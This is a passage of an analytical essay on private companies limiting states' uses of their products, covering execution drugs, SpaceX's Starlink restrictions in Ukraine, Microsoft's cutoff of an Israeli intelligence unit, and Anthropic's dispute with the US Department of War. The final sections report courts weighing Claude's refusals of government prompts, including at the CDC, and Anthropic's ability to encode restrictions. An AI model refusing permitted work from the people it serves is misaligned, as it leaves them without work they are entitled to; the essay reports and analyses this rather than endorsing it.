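The best answer to Alito is that legislatures could still decide whether to keep the death penalty. They could authorise another method, as several did, or abolish the penalty, as 11 states have done in the last 20 years. The drug makers' refusal blocked one method for years, but it didn't decide whether states could carry out death sentences. The makers came much closer to a veto over painless executions with an approved drug. Alito seems to have had painless executions in mind, because he told the prisoners'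 lawyer that they were possible. But the courts had sentenced these prisoners to death before the dispute began, so it is fairer to describe the states' aim as carrying out those sentences.

### Answers to the five questions

When a drug maker refused to supply executions, states could at first usually switch to another drug in time. After May 2016 no approved maker was willing to supply drugs for executions, and states had to rely on compounding pharmacies or other sources they often kept secret.

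States could still execute prisoners without the drug makers' products by using gas or firing squads. A state might need a new law to use these methods, though, and some prisoners may have suffered more.

*Who set the options and defined the terms?* Legislatures chose the lawful execution methods, and the drug makers and European governments decided which drugs were available for them. Defining "execution" caused little trouble, because people can agree on what counts as one much more easily than on what counts as mass surveillance.

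Drug makers could not interfere at will while their product was in use, because they had no way to disable a vial in a prison's storeroom. Pfizer could only demand its drug back, and Alvogen needed a judge to block the use of its drug.

Those affected by a drug maker's decision could only partly contest it before someone outside the company. Nevada could defend itself in court when Alvogen tried to control a drug the state already had. But states generally could not make a company sell, and prisoners and victims' families had no say in its policy.

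## SpaceX and Ukraine's use of Starlink

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, keeps control of its Starlink internet service while customers use it, unlike a drug company, which cannot control a drug once a prison has it. Ukraine's army has relied on Starlink since the first days of Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, and SpaceX has several times limited what the army could do with it.

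### How the operator switches service on and off

A Starlink terminal is a dish about the size of a pizza box that exchanges signals with satellites in low orbit. All its traffic runs over SpaceX's network, so the company decides which connections to accept. SpaceX can limit service to certain areas ("geofencing"), accept or reject particular terminals, and disconnect terminals that move faster than a set speed. The speed limit cuts off fast drones without affecting stationary terminals.

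Early in the war, a cyberattack that Western officials blame on Russia disrupted another satellite operator. Mykhailo Fedorov, a Ukrainian deputy prime minister, asked Musk on Twitter for Starlink terminals, and Musk replied ten hours later that the service was active. By April 2025 Ukraine had received more than 50,000 terminals, according to a Reuters investigation republished by Insurance Journal (2025). SpaceX provided the first batch, while Poland bought about half the total and pays for the subscriptions.

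Ukrainian commanders use Starlink to talk to their units, artillery crews use it to aim, and drone operators use it to watch video of their targets. Its large number of satellites makes it hard to jam. In 2025, an analyst at the consulting firm Novaspace told Reuters that no existing system could replace it. The nearest rival, the European service OneWeb, had about 650 satellites in low orbit, compared with Starlink's 7,900. A senior Ukrainian official said that building a substitute takes time and money.

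### Crimea and Kherson in 2022

In September 2022 Ukraine planned a drone attack on the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Musk that Musk had ordered Starlink to disable coverage there to stop the attack. Musk denied this and said he had refused an emergency request from Ukraine to switch coverage on, because agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war and conflict escalation" (Fortune (2023)). Isaacson then conceded that his account was wrong.

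Everyone now agrees that Musk refused, but it is less clear whether there had ever been coverage to turn off. Musk said there had not. But the Washington Post, in a correction (quoted by The Daily Wire) to its extract from the book, wrote that he had "already disabled" coverage within 100 km of the Crimean coast before the attack began.

Space4Peace's *Elon Musk biographer admits suggestion SpaceX head blocked Ukraine drone attack* reports that Musk thought the correction mattered because the "onus is meaningfully different" if he refused a request and did not deliberately change the service to thwart Ukraine. The distinction is generally fair, since a company that declines to extend its service leaves the customer no worse off. But Isaacson also reported that Musk said the policy was already in place and the Ukrainians did not know about it. They had therefore planned an attack that relied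 on coverage that did not exist, and they discovered this too late to make a plan that didn't need it.

The second episode that September was more serious, but the evidence for it is weaker. Three people familiar with the order told Reuters that Musk had a senior engineer cut coverage in areas including Kherson, which Ukrainian troops were then trying to retake. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Surveillance drones lost their connection, and long-range artillery units struggled to hit targets. A Ukrainian military official said an attempt to surround Russian troops at the town of Beryslav failed as a result.

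SpaceX called the report "inaccurate" but did not say what was wrong, and Musk did not respond to Reuters. Several Ukrainians who were near the front confirmed the outage, though one said it lasted for hours and another for days. The claim that Musk ordered it depends on the three unnamed people, who believed he was afraid that Ukraine's advance would provoke a Russian nuclear attack. SpaceX could also have had a more ordinary reason for a shut-off, though none of the three gave it. To keep Russian troops off its network, SpaceX would have to cut service in the territory they hold, and Ukrainian troops who then advanced into that territory would lose their connection.

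Ukraine later retook both Beryslav and the city of Kherson. So even if Reuters is right about the order, SpaceX could spoil one operation and slow the campaign, probably increasing Ukraine's losses, but it could not stop Ukraine from retaking Kherson.

### Weapons use and the Pentagon contract

SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said in February 2023 that Starlink "was never intended to be weaponized" and that Ukraine had used it in ways that were "not part of any agreement" (Breaking Defense (2023)). The company had taken steps to stop the Ukrainian military from controlling drones with Starlink (Roulette (2023)), but Shotwell did not say what the steps were.

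Defense One's *Decrying Starlink's 'Weaponization,' SpaceX Cuts Support for Ukrainian Military* (2023) pointed out that the US Army had been using Starlink in experiments meant to help it fire on targets faster, so SpaceX does not seem to have objected to weapons as such. The line between communication and weapons use is also hard to draw. A dish on an exploding boat is weapons use, but a dish that sends a target's position to an artillery crew could be either. SpaceX drew this line itself and did not enforce it consistently. By 2025 Ukrainians were openly fitting Starlink antennas to sea drones and bombers, and Reuters could not establish whether this was against the company's wishes.

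In mid-2023 the US Department of Defense signed an agreement to pay for Starlink in Ukraine. Its terms are secret, but the research firm Quilty Space estimates its value at $537 million. SpaceX also licenses a military version of the service, Starshield, to the US government, and Ukraine's forces use both.

Before the contract, Ukraine's service depended partly on Musk's willingness to keep providing it for free. In October 2022 he wrote that SpaceX could not fund it indefinitely, but the next day he wrote "To hell with it" and promised to continue. A paid contract obliged SpaceX to provide the service and let the Department insist on it, but gave Ukraine much less leverage because the Department was the customer.

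### "If I turned it off"

In March 2025 Musk wrote that Starlink was the backbone of the Ukrainian army and that "their entire front line would collapse if I turned it off." When this caused alarm, he promised that, however much he disagreed with Ukraine's policy, "Starlink will never turn off its terminals" and that he would not use it as a bargaining chip (CircleID).

Musk may have meant the promise, but Ukraine could not enforce it, and he could change his mind. The dependence therefore counts as domination even in the many months when Starlink worked normally. Ukraine's army could use its main communications network because the owner chose to let it, much like the slave in Pettit's example, whose kind master leaves him alone.

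Ukrainian officials had reason to be careful about what they said. Reuters reports that after the Kherson outage they worked to charm Musk, and in November 2022 Fedorov publicly said he trusted Starlink. In August 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky gave Musk the Order of Freedom, one of Ukraine's highest honours (Associated Press' *Zelenskyy gives Ukraine's Order of Freedom award to Musk* (2026)). Four days earlier, Zelensky had told reporters that Musk saw the use of Starlink on drones over Russian territory as an escalation, but "may change his mind once he sees further arguments" (The Kyiv Independent's *Musk 'may change his mind' on using Starlink over Russian territory* (2026)).

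The praise may still have been sincere. Ukraine had a great deal to thank Musk for, and a government might give a company's owner a medal even if it didn't depend on the company. But an outsider can't tell gratitude from caution when the person being thanked can switch off the army's communications.

Starlink can also fail without anyone deciding to restrict it. In July 2025 a software fault took the network down worldwide for several hours, and a Ukrainian commander wrote that it was down along the entire front. The outage showed how much the army relied on one network. Users often cannot tell a fault from a deliberate restriction. During the Kherson outage, the troops did not know whether the cause was a technical problem, sabotage or something else.

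### The terminal controls of 2026

By early 2026 Russian forces were also using Starlink without authorisation, including on strike drones. SpaceX responded by cutting off terminals that moved faster than about 75 to 90 km/h, just below the cruising speed of those drones. Terminals registered to Ukrainian brigades could be exempted through a whitelist of approved devices (DroneXL, 2026). Ukraine then disconnected unregistered terminals altogether, which Fedorov said was done "in cooperation with SpaceX" (Tech Newsday, *Ukraine says Starlink curbs have slowed Russian drone attacks*). Both sides said the whitelist quickly hampered Russian operations (TWZ, *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk’s Starlink Restrictions*).

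The whitelist was the best result Ukraine got from SpaceX's control over the network, and the Ukrainian government had a say in it. A network that nobody could switch off would have kept serving the Russian drones. But the whitelist also showed how precisely SpaceX could choose which terminals in the same area to serve.

On 14 October Ukraine's forces found that their Starshield terminals no longer worked above about 160 km/h. Drones stopped in mid-flight and fell, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk's Starlink and Starshield, and what they mean to Ukraine*. The speed limit lasted ten days and also affected the interceptors that Ukraine uses against Russia's jet-powered drones.

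The people who might have ordered the restrictions gave conflicting accounts. Musk first said that the US government owned and controlled Starshield, so the decision was not his (Mukhina (2026), in *Starshield systems are owned and controlled by the US government*). President Trump said, "It wasn't me, and I don't think it was Elon" (Arhirova (2026), in a report on the administration's mixed messages that takes its title from the remark). CBS News, citing unnamed sources, reported that the restrictions followed a decision by Musk (*Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say*).

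On 24 October, after full speed had returned, Musk wrote that Ukraine had broken Starlink's terms by using a civilian service "for offensive drone strikes to kill people" and that SpaceX had closed the loophole. He still said that the government controlled any changes to Starshield, according to KSL's *Musk says he was behind Starlink speed restriction*. Vice President JD Vance hinted that the White House had coordinated with Musk, while Hegseth and Secretary of State Marco Rubio denied that the administration was involved. Ukrainian officials dispute that Ukraine broke the terms (Scripps News' *Ukraine disputes Elon Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms* (2026)).

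Musk's admission covers only the commercial service, so it is still unclear who slowed Starshield, the version Ukraine's drones mostly depend on. In November, Ukraine reported Starshield was failing again, just as American envoys arrived in Moscow for peace talks. SpaceX said it had imposed no restrictions and the problem was technical. That may be true, but after October Ukraine had little reason to trust the company's explanation.

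### The case for SpaceX

SpaceX has better arguments than its critics often acknowledge, but they fit some episodes better than others. US sanctions would have made it illegal to provide service in Crimea. If that was why Starlink had no coverage there, public officials had set the limit and SpaceX was only obeying the law. But Musk said he refused to extend coverage mostly because of the risk of escalation. Sanctions also don't explain the Kherson shutdown well, because Reuters' sources said coverage there had been active until the order to cut it.

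There were grounds to fear escalation. Vladimir Putin had threatened to use nuclear weapons that September, and some senior US officials took the threat seriously. Russia had also warned the United Nations that "quasi-civilian infrastructure may become a legitimate target for retaliation", which clearly could include SpaceX's satellites. A company is entitled to worry about its own property, but how much nuclear risk to accept in supporting an ally is clearly a decision for government. Musk was in touch with American officials in those weeks and could have asked them to decide. There is no public evidence that they wanted the Kherson shut-off.

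SpaceX had also given Ukraine a great deal. Musk said in October 2022 that the company would have spent $100 million by the end of the year. Without its help, Ukraine would have had far fewer options. Donors can usually set conditions and stop giving, but they have less freedom to choose when they stop, because withdrawing help can endanger people who are relying on it. SpaceX was not a donor for the terminals whose subscriptions Poland paid.

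The most persuasive argument is that a private company should not have to take part in an attack. It applies best to Crimea, where Ukraine asked SpaceX to switch on service for a particular strike. A firm that has to turn on a signal before an army's drones can reach their targets has some responsibility for what the drones do, unlike a firm that sells an army a truck and does not choose where the army drives it.

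Because SpaceX could still control Starlink service during a battle, both helping and refusing to help were decisions about the battle. It could have avoided some of that responsibility by giving a government control of military service, which is roughly what Starshield was meant to do. Unlike SpaceX, Anthropic could not shut off the Claude models it had delivered to the Department of War.

### Whom the contract protected

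For the United States, the 2023 contract probably made SpaceX's power less arbitrary. The Department of Defense pays for the service and can enforce the contract's terms, and SpaceX, which had about $22 billion in US government contracts by 2025, has strong reasons to keep the department satisfied. But this protection was incomplete. During a public quarrel with Trump in 2025, Musk threatened to decommission the spacecraft that takes American astronauts into orbit. He soon retracted the threat, but NASA's lawyers felt they had to consider whether it amounted to notice that he was ending SpaceX's contract with the agency.

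The contract was useful to Ukraine while the US government wanted it to have Starlink, but it also gave the government influence over the service. Reuters reported in February 2025 that American negotiators seeking rights to Ukraine's minerals had raised the possibility of shutting off Starlink. Musk denied this. If the report is right, the US government, which was supposed to check SpaceX's power over the service, was using that power to threaten Ukraine.

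Since then Ukraine seems to have needed the goodwill of both SpaceX, which can throttle the service, and the US government, which owns or pays for much of it. The two may restrain each other when they disagree, but in October 2026 each could say that the other was responsible. The Wall Street Journal reported that Trump phoned Musk on 21 October and asked him to lift the restrictions. If so, the government's ownership of Starshield did not give the president practical control over it.

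It matters who gave the order. If the US government did, officials answerable to American voters made a decision about American foreign policy, however badly it treated an ally. If Musk acted alone, one businessman changed that policy for ten days. Ukrainians could not vote out the person responsible in either case.

Nine US senators, four Republicans and five Democrats, asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate Starlink outages in Ukraine. The office declined and suggested that they ask the Air Force and the Space Force (Meduza's *Pentagon watchdog declines to investigate Starlink outages in Ukraine* (2026)). It told them that the dispute was a contractual matter (ABC News' *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine* (2026)). That leaves the dispute to the parties to the contract, and Ukraine is not one of them. In November two Democratic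 senators, Jeanne Shaheen and Chris Coons, gave Musk until the end of the month to confirm that SpaceX had kept its records (YAC News' *Senate Democrats demand Elon Musk preserve SpaceX records* (2026)).

### Answers to the five questions

No service comparable to Starlink existed in 2022, so Ukraine could not replace it in time. Ukraine's drones still depended on Starlink four years later.

When Starlink was cut off or limited, Ukraine could sometimes reach the same end by other means. It retook Kherson despite the outage, but during the October 2026 cap Zelensky said that Ukraine could not use the network to intercept jet-powered drones.

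At first, SpaceX alone set the options and decided what counted as offensive use. After 2023, the US government shared that role, but it is hard to say how far because the contract is secret. Ukraine contributed mainly to the whitelist.

SpaceX could interfere with its product at will while it was in use, and Musk has acknowledged interfering with Starlink in October 2026. It is still unclear whether SpaceX or the US government slowed Starshield.

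Ukraine had no evident way to challenge a Starlink shut-off before an independent body, so it had to rely on diplomacy. The US government could at least enforce its own contract with SpaceX, but the soldiers who lost their connection could neither enforce a contract nor use diplomacy.

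## Microsoft and an Israeli military intelligence unit

Microsoft, like SpaceX, can switch off a service while an army is using it. SpaceX can track a terminal's location and speed, but Microsoft promises not to look at what customers store on Azure, its platform for renting out storage and computing power. Microsoft still disabled some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit in September 2025, after evidence emerged that the unit had used them for mass surveillance.

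### "A million calls an hour"

Unit 8200 is the Israeli military's surveillance agency, comparable to the US National Security Agency. On 6 August 2025, The Guardian's *‘A million calls an hour’* reported that the unit had been storing recordings of Palestinians' mobile phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud platform since 2022. The investigation, conducted with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, drew on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from the company and Israeli intelligence.

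The unit went to Microsoft because the military's own servers could not hold a whole population's calls. Officers previously had to pick a target before they could intercept that person's conversations. With Azure they could store millions of calls a day, usually for about a month, and replay the earlier calls of anyone who later interested them. By July 2025 Microsoft's Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though some of it may have belonged to other units.

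Sources from the unit said officers used the calls to help identify bombing targets in Gaza and to find excuses for arrests in the West Bank. Several also said the system had prevented deadly attacks on Israelis. The military said it followed international law. It later denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data, which is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's subsequent findings.

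It is less clear what Microsoft knew. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, met the unit's commander in late 2021 and, according to company records, supported moving much of the unit's data to Azure. Microsoft said that Nadella attended only the last ten minutes and that nobody discussed what the data contained. The Guardian also reported that the commander does not seem to have mentioned phone calls. But the leaked documents suggest that Microsoft engineers expected the data to include audio files.

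### Enforcing a limit without looking

In May 2025, before the Guardian's report, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had interviewed dozens of employees and found no evidence that the Israeli military had used the company's technology to harm people in Gaza or had broken its terms. Nine days after the report, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review and said that its standard terms prohibited storing calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians.

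In May, Microsoft had described those terms as a ban on harming people or affecting them in ways the law prohibits, without mentioning mass surveillance. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, names the two documents the company relied on, the Acceptable Use Policy and the Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct, and describes them as prohibiting uses that "facilitate the mass surveillance of civilian populations". The rule may well be old, but Microsoft chose to emphasise it after the Guardian had described the project.

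On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some Israeli defence ministry subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services. According to Smith's *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, the investigators searched Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, without opening the ministry's content. They found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's story, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands.

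Records like these only partly reveal what a customer is storing. A bill can show that a customer stores thousands of terabytes in the Netherlands, but not whether the data is phone calls or satellite photographs. Emails may show what engineers thought it was. Microsoft had to rely on other people for the rest. Smith thanked the Guardian because some of its sources outside Microsoft "had information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

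The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* criticised the final report because nobody had examined the contents of the data. This is a weakness, but examining them could be worse. If Microsoft opened a customer's files whenever a newspaper accused the customer of something, hospitals and law firms would have good reason to leave. In this case, Microsoft's investigators would also have had to listen to Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft instead gave the ministry a chance to show that its use complied with the terms, which is sensible when only the customer can see the data.

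Microsoft's staff in Israel could have told headquarters more. In May 2026, Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that the head of the Israeli subsidiary was leaving after an internal investigation into claims that its managers had not been open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reported that several employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were still reservists. Microsoft now plans to change how it handles employees' security clearances in some countries. If a clearance obliges employees to keep a customer's secrets from Microsoft, headquarters may not find out when that customer breaks the company's rules.

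Other employees had pressed the company for months. Protesters interrupted Nadella's speech at a conference in May and occupied Smith's office in August, and Datamation's *Microsoft Blocks Israeli Military Access to AI and Cloud* reports that Microsoft fired four employees. The public record does not show whether the second review succeeded because of this pressure or because the Guardian had given investigators something specific to look for. Microsoft did not detect the project on its own, and a customer that was better at keeping secrets might have carried on indefinitely.

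### What changed and what continued

Unit 8200 moved the data off Microsoft's servers within days of the August report, according to Datamation, so the data was apparently gone before Microsoft disabled anything. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead, according to the Guardian reporting reproduced in BHRRC's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the Guardian's questions. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) quotes Israeli military officials who told local media that they had backed up the data and that the cutoff had not damaged operations. Officials would have reason to say this even if the move had caused problems.

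This was the first known time during the Gaza war that a major American technology company withdrew a product from the Israeli army (Abraham, 2025). But Microsoft still supplies the ministry with software, cloud services, cybersecurity and AI, including translation. In August 2026 protest organisers were still calling on it to cut all ties with the military, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026).

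In autumn 2025 Microsoft gave employees a new channel for reporting concerns, anonymously if they wished. When it closed its inquiry in June 2026, it promised to vet national security contracts more strictly before signing them and to review periodically how customers' projects change. Better vetting would make the company less reliant on journalists to uncover problems. Globes reported that Israeli defence units had moved a significant part of their cloud work to Amazon and Google. The defence ministry's contract with Microsoft was due for renewal at the end of 2026, and both sides reportedly wanted a smaller deal.

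### A foreign state

The people affected by Microsoft's decision could not vote for a legislature with the power to overrule the company, as they usually can when a company limits its own government. Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank do not vote in Israeli elections, Israelis do not elect the US Congress, and neither group had a say in Microsoft's decisions.

Israelis could still complain that a foreign company had restricted an army that answers to their elected government. The complaint would be stronger if their parliament had openly authorised the collection of everyone's calls, but the unit ran the project in secret. The complaint has even less force against the Palestinians whose calls the unit recorded, because on Pettit's view a state's claim to be free of outside power depends on whether it represents the people it rules. Microsoft doesn't represent those Palestinians either,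 since they had no way to make it stop providing the service in 2022 and would have none if it resumed.

Berger, a legal scholar who once clerked at Israel's Supreme Court, thinks companies may have to act as a check in such cases. He argues that courts tend to defer to governments on security. Unit 8200 also had a strong incentive to expand surveillance after failing to foresee the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. But he doubts that companies are well placed to judge which programmes are justified, and suggests that American lawmakers consider whether the federal government should have a say. That would involve public officials in the decision, but ones whom neither Israelis nor Palestinians elect.

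European privacy law might offer a better check, because Microsoft stored the data in Europe. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties has complained to Ireland's data protection regulator that processing the data facilitated war crimes (BHRRC's *Data protection complaint filed against Microsoft in Ireland*). Irish officials don't answer to Palestinians either, but unlike Microsoft's managers, they have to apply a law that the company didn't write. Globes suggests that Microsoft was also worried about legal trouble in Europe, so its decision may not have been purely a matter of principle.

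### A general rule, applied late

Microsoft applied a rule that covers all its customers, rather than deciding whether a particular airstrike or arrest should go ahead. Its decision was therefore less like an operational veto than Musk's refusal to extend Starlink coverage for the attack on Crimea was.

But the unit had been building its system on Azure for three years by then. Berger warns that a company should be extremely cautious about cutting off a security agency that stores its data on the company's servers. The newspapers gave the unit seven weeks' warning. If Microsoft had disabled the subscriptions on the day of the report, it might have locked officers out of their archive, including any calls they needed to prevent an attack. The delay was fairer to the unit, but it also gave the unit time to take everything it had collected.

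It is also unclear what the rule covers. Berger asks whether Microsoft objected to the surveillance itself or only to hosting it on its cloud. If it objected to the surveillance, he asks whether it should also worry about a government using Word, Excel or Windows. Microsoft has not cut off the ministry's desktop software, so in practice it seems to have drawn the line at storing and analysing the calls. That line is defensible because the unit could not do those jobs with its own equipment, but a customer could not have worked it out from the words "mass surveillance".

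### Two other clouds

Amazon and Google had won Nimbus, Israel's main government cloud contract, in 2021. With three equally good suppliers, Coleman's measure gives each a power of 1/7 to prevent the state from acting. Microsoft's real power was probably lower, because its competitors seem to have been willing to sell. Globes reports that people in the industry believe Amazon's and Google's agreements allow the government freer use of data and are hard for the companies to cancel.

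There is no public evidence that the surveillance stopped. Microsoft ended its part in it. That may be all a company acting from conscience needs to do, but the people under surveillance may not have noticed any difference. The digital rights group EFF asked Google and Amazon how they were keeping their human rights promises, and neither gave a substantive answer.

Governments may also have learned from the refusal to choose suppliers that can't refuse. A defence ministry that has lost a service will probably examine the cancellation clause in its next contract more closely. Berger expects that if such cutoffs became common, security agencies might avoid private companies for this work, especially foreign ones. Either response would make it harder for other companies to enforce limits.

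### The prosecutor's email account

A few months before the Guardian's report, Microsoft was in a dispute about the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which tries people for war crimes. The court had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and in February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. Americans who provide services to a sanctioned person risk up to 20 years in prison, according to *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*.

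In May, court staff told the Associated Press that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address, forcing him to move to a Swiss provider (Quell, 2025, *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*). Microsoft replied that it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's "disconnection", and that "at no point did Microsoft cease or suspend its services to the ICC".

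Both accounts could be literally true, since Khan could lose his account while the court kept its service, but neither establishes who made the decision. Satariano and Smialek (2025) reported that Microsoft suspended the account in consultation with the court and had since changed its policy. Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence* reports that the company later told British MPs the decision was the court's, then apologised for an inaccuracy in its evidence and asked for the record to be corrected. The court declined to answer Politico's questions about the matter, according to Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC*.

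The US government set this limit, and Microsoft's usage rules played no part in it. Microsoft's control over email accounts made the limit effective against the International Criminal Court, even though the United States is not a member. The court also took much longer than Unit 8200 to leave Microsoft. It announced a switch to German open-source software in October 2025 and had stopped using Microsoft's software by September 2026, according to Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026).

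In October the US government extended sanctions to the whole court. A Treasury licence with no fixed term still allows American IT companies to serve it, according to *媒體：國際刑事法院儘管遭受制裁仍能繼續與美國IT公司合作* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik's summary of a Dutch newspaper report. The court can therefore keep using any American software it still has only as long as the US government allows it.

### Answers to the five questions

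Israel could apparently replace Microsoft quickly. Unit 8200 reportedly moved its data within days, before Microsoft disabled anything, and at least two other large suppliers were available.

Whether the state could reach the same end without Microsoft depends on the unit's aim. The unit had followed particular suspects before it used Azure, but keeping everyone's calls took far more storage than the military had, so for that the unit still depended on some outside supplier.

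Microsoft wrote the terms and decided that they covered the unit's project. The ministry had a chance to argue otherwise, but Microsoft made the final decision.

Microsoft was technically able to cut off the service while the unit was using it, and did so. Its terms and its promise not to read customers' content limited when it would act, but Microsoft itself judged whether it had followed them.

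The ministry could put its case to Microsoft, but there is no public sign that it challenged the decision in court or arbitration. Palestinians had no part in that process. The closest thing to an outside hearing is the complaint to the Irish regulator, which concerns Microsoft's handling of Palestinians' data, not its decision to stop providing services.

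## Anthropic's two refused uses and the US Department of War

Unlike Microsoft, which could switch off the services that Unit 8200 was using, Anthropic could not switch off the Claude models that the US Department of War was running. It had two prohibitions in its usage policy, which it refused to drop in February 2026. The government responded by ordering every federal agency to stop using Claude and telling defence contractors to stop doing business with the company. Two federal courts have ruled on that response, and they disagree about how much power Anthropic had over the Department.

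### Two years under the same limits

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Department of War and outside cloud providers test new models before the Department approves them for Claude Gov, the national security version of Claude. They give each model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with baseline results and human answers. Anthropic responds to feedback but does not run or supervise these tests.

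The US District Court for the Northern District of California described the history between Anthropic and the Department in its August 2026 ruling, and most of it is undisputed. The Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months. In July 2025 the Department's AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and the next month the General Services Administration agreed to make Claude Gov available to all three branches of government. The Department's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare throughout the relationship. The Department did not identify Anthropic as a possible supply chain risk until March 2026.

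The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's AI platform. The Department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the Department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on the two refused uses. From December to early March, Dario Amodei and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language. The court described these exchanges as polite.

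Amodei's reasons were partly technical. He doubted that Claude could run an autonomous weapon reliably, and he thought it might collect more information about Americans in surveillance work than the user intended. In an email of 15 January he wrote that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail and not from "second-guessing" the Department's expertise. But the company also said that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values".

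The technical reasons alone would support a warning better than a prohibition. A manufacturer that doubts its product can do a job usually tells the buyer, who can test it and decide. The Department already tests every Claude model. Anthropic therefore needed a further reason to refuse, such as the danger to people who never agreed to the risk. Its objection to surveillance also went beyond reliability, because a model that made no mistakes would be even better at monitoring everyone.

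### Ten days in February and March

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and did not suggest that the models were unsafe or insecure. Then he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop the Department, its partners and every other agency from working with it. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

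Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Department of War and others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that period. About an hour later Hegseth ordered the designation. He also announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, although Anthropic would keep serving the Department for up to six months.

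Hegseth's formal determination, dated 3 March, was narrower than his post. It barred Anthropic from contracts and subcontracts for national security systems but did not forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. Still, the government had never before applied this label to an American company, according to Quartz (2026). A few days later, the Department's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

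Michael had set out the government's reasons in a four-page memo written on 2 March. He argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the model might "drift" as the company fed it new data. He also complained that Anthropic wanted limits beyond those set by law, had claimed a role in approving operations, and was using the negotiations for publicity. Yet on the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received the designation letter, Michael sent Amodei updated contract language and told him, "I think we are very close here."

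### What each court thought Anthropic could do

Hegseth had based the designation on two statutes, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts. One statute was section 3252 of the military code, which Congress passed in 2010 because it feared attacks through the global technology trade. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the District Court ruled on the designation under that section and on Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. The other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, sends challenges straight to the D.C. Circuit. A panel there ruled two to one for the Department on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined.

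| | District Court | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 (2010) | Supply Chain Security Act (2018) |
| Whose conduct can create a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Anthropic's means of limiting military use | A contract, once it has delivered the model | Restrictions encoded in the model, as well as the contract |
| Main reason for the government's action | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
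| Did Anthropic have a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes, after the exclusion |
| Winner | Anthropic, on nearly all claims | The Department |

The statutes differ, so each court could be right about whether Anthropic met the definition it applied. Their readings of the facts are harder to reconcile.

Lin focused on models that the Department was already using. Anthropic could do nothing to such a model and could not see what officers asked it, and the model does not change on its own after delivery. These facts ruled out the main danger described in Michael's memo, and the government stopped defending that part of the memo in court. Its lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might hide a change in a future model. Lin noted that the Department already tested each model before deploying it, and that the memo did not explain why the tests would miss such a change.

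The D.C. Circuit majority focused on what Anthropic does before it delivers a model. The company has, for example, blocked Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, so it can build a model that declines certain work. Katsas thought this supported the Department's fear that Claude would not do what the Department needed. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May he had worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and that Rao had called it "a fundamental black box".

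The two accounts of Anthropic's power are compatible. Anthropic could change future versions of Claude Gov but not the version the Department already had. The Department could keep the model it had tested and turn down the next one. This would put it at a disadvantage gradually, as the old model fell behind, rather than suddenly in the middle of a battle. Someone who fears dependence on a supplier can still reasonably object to that, but it is much less power than SpaceX has over Ukraine's terminals.

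### The refusals at a health agency

The D.C. Circuit treated past refusals of government tasks as evidence that these encoded restrictions mattered. In California, the government's lawyers repeatedly brought up prompts that Claude had refused at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the ordinary commercial model.

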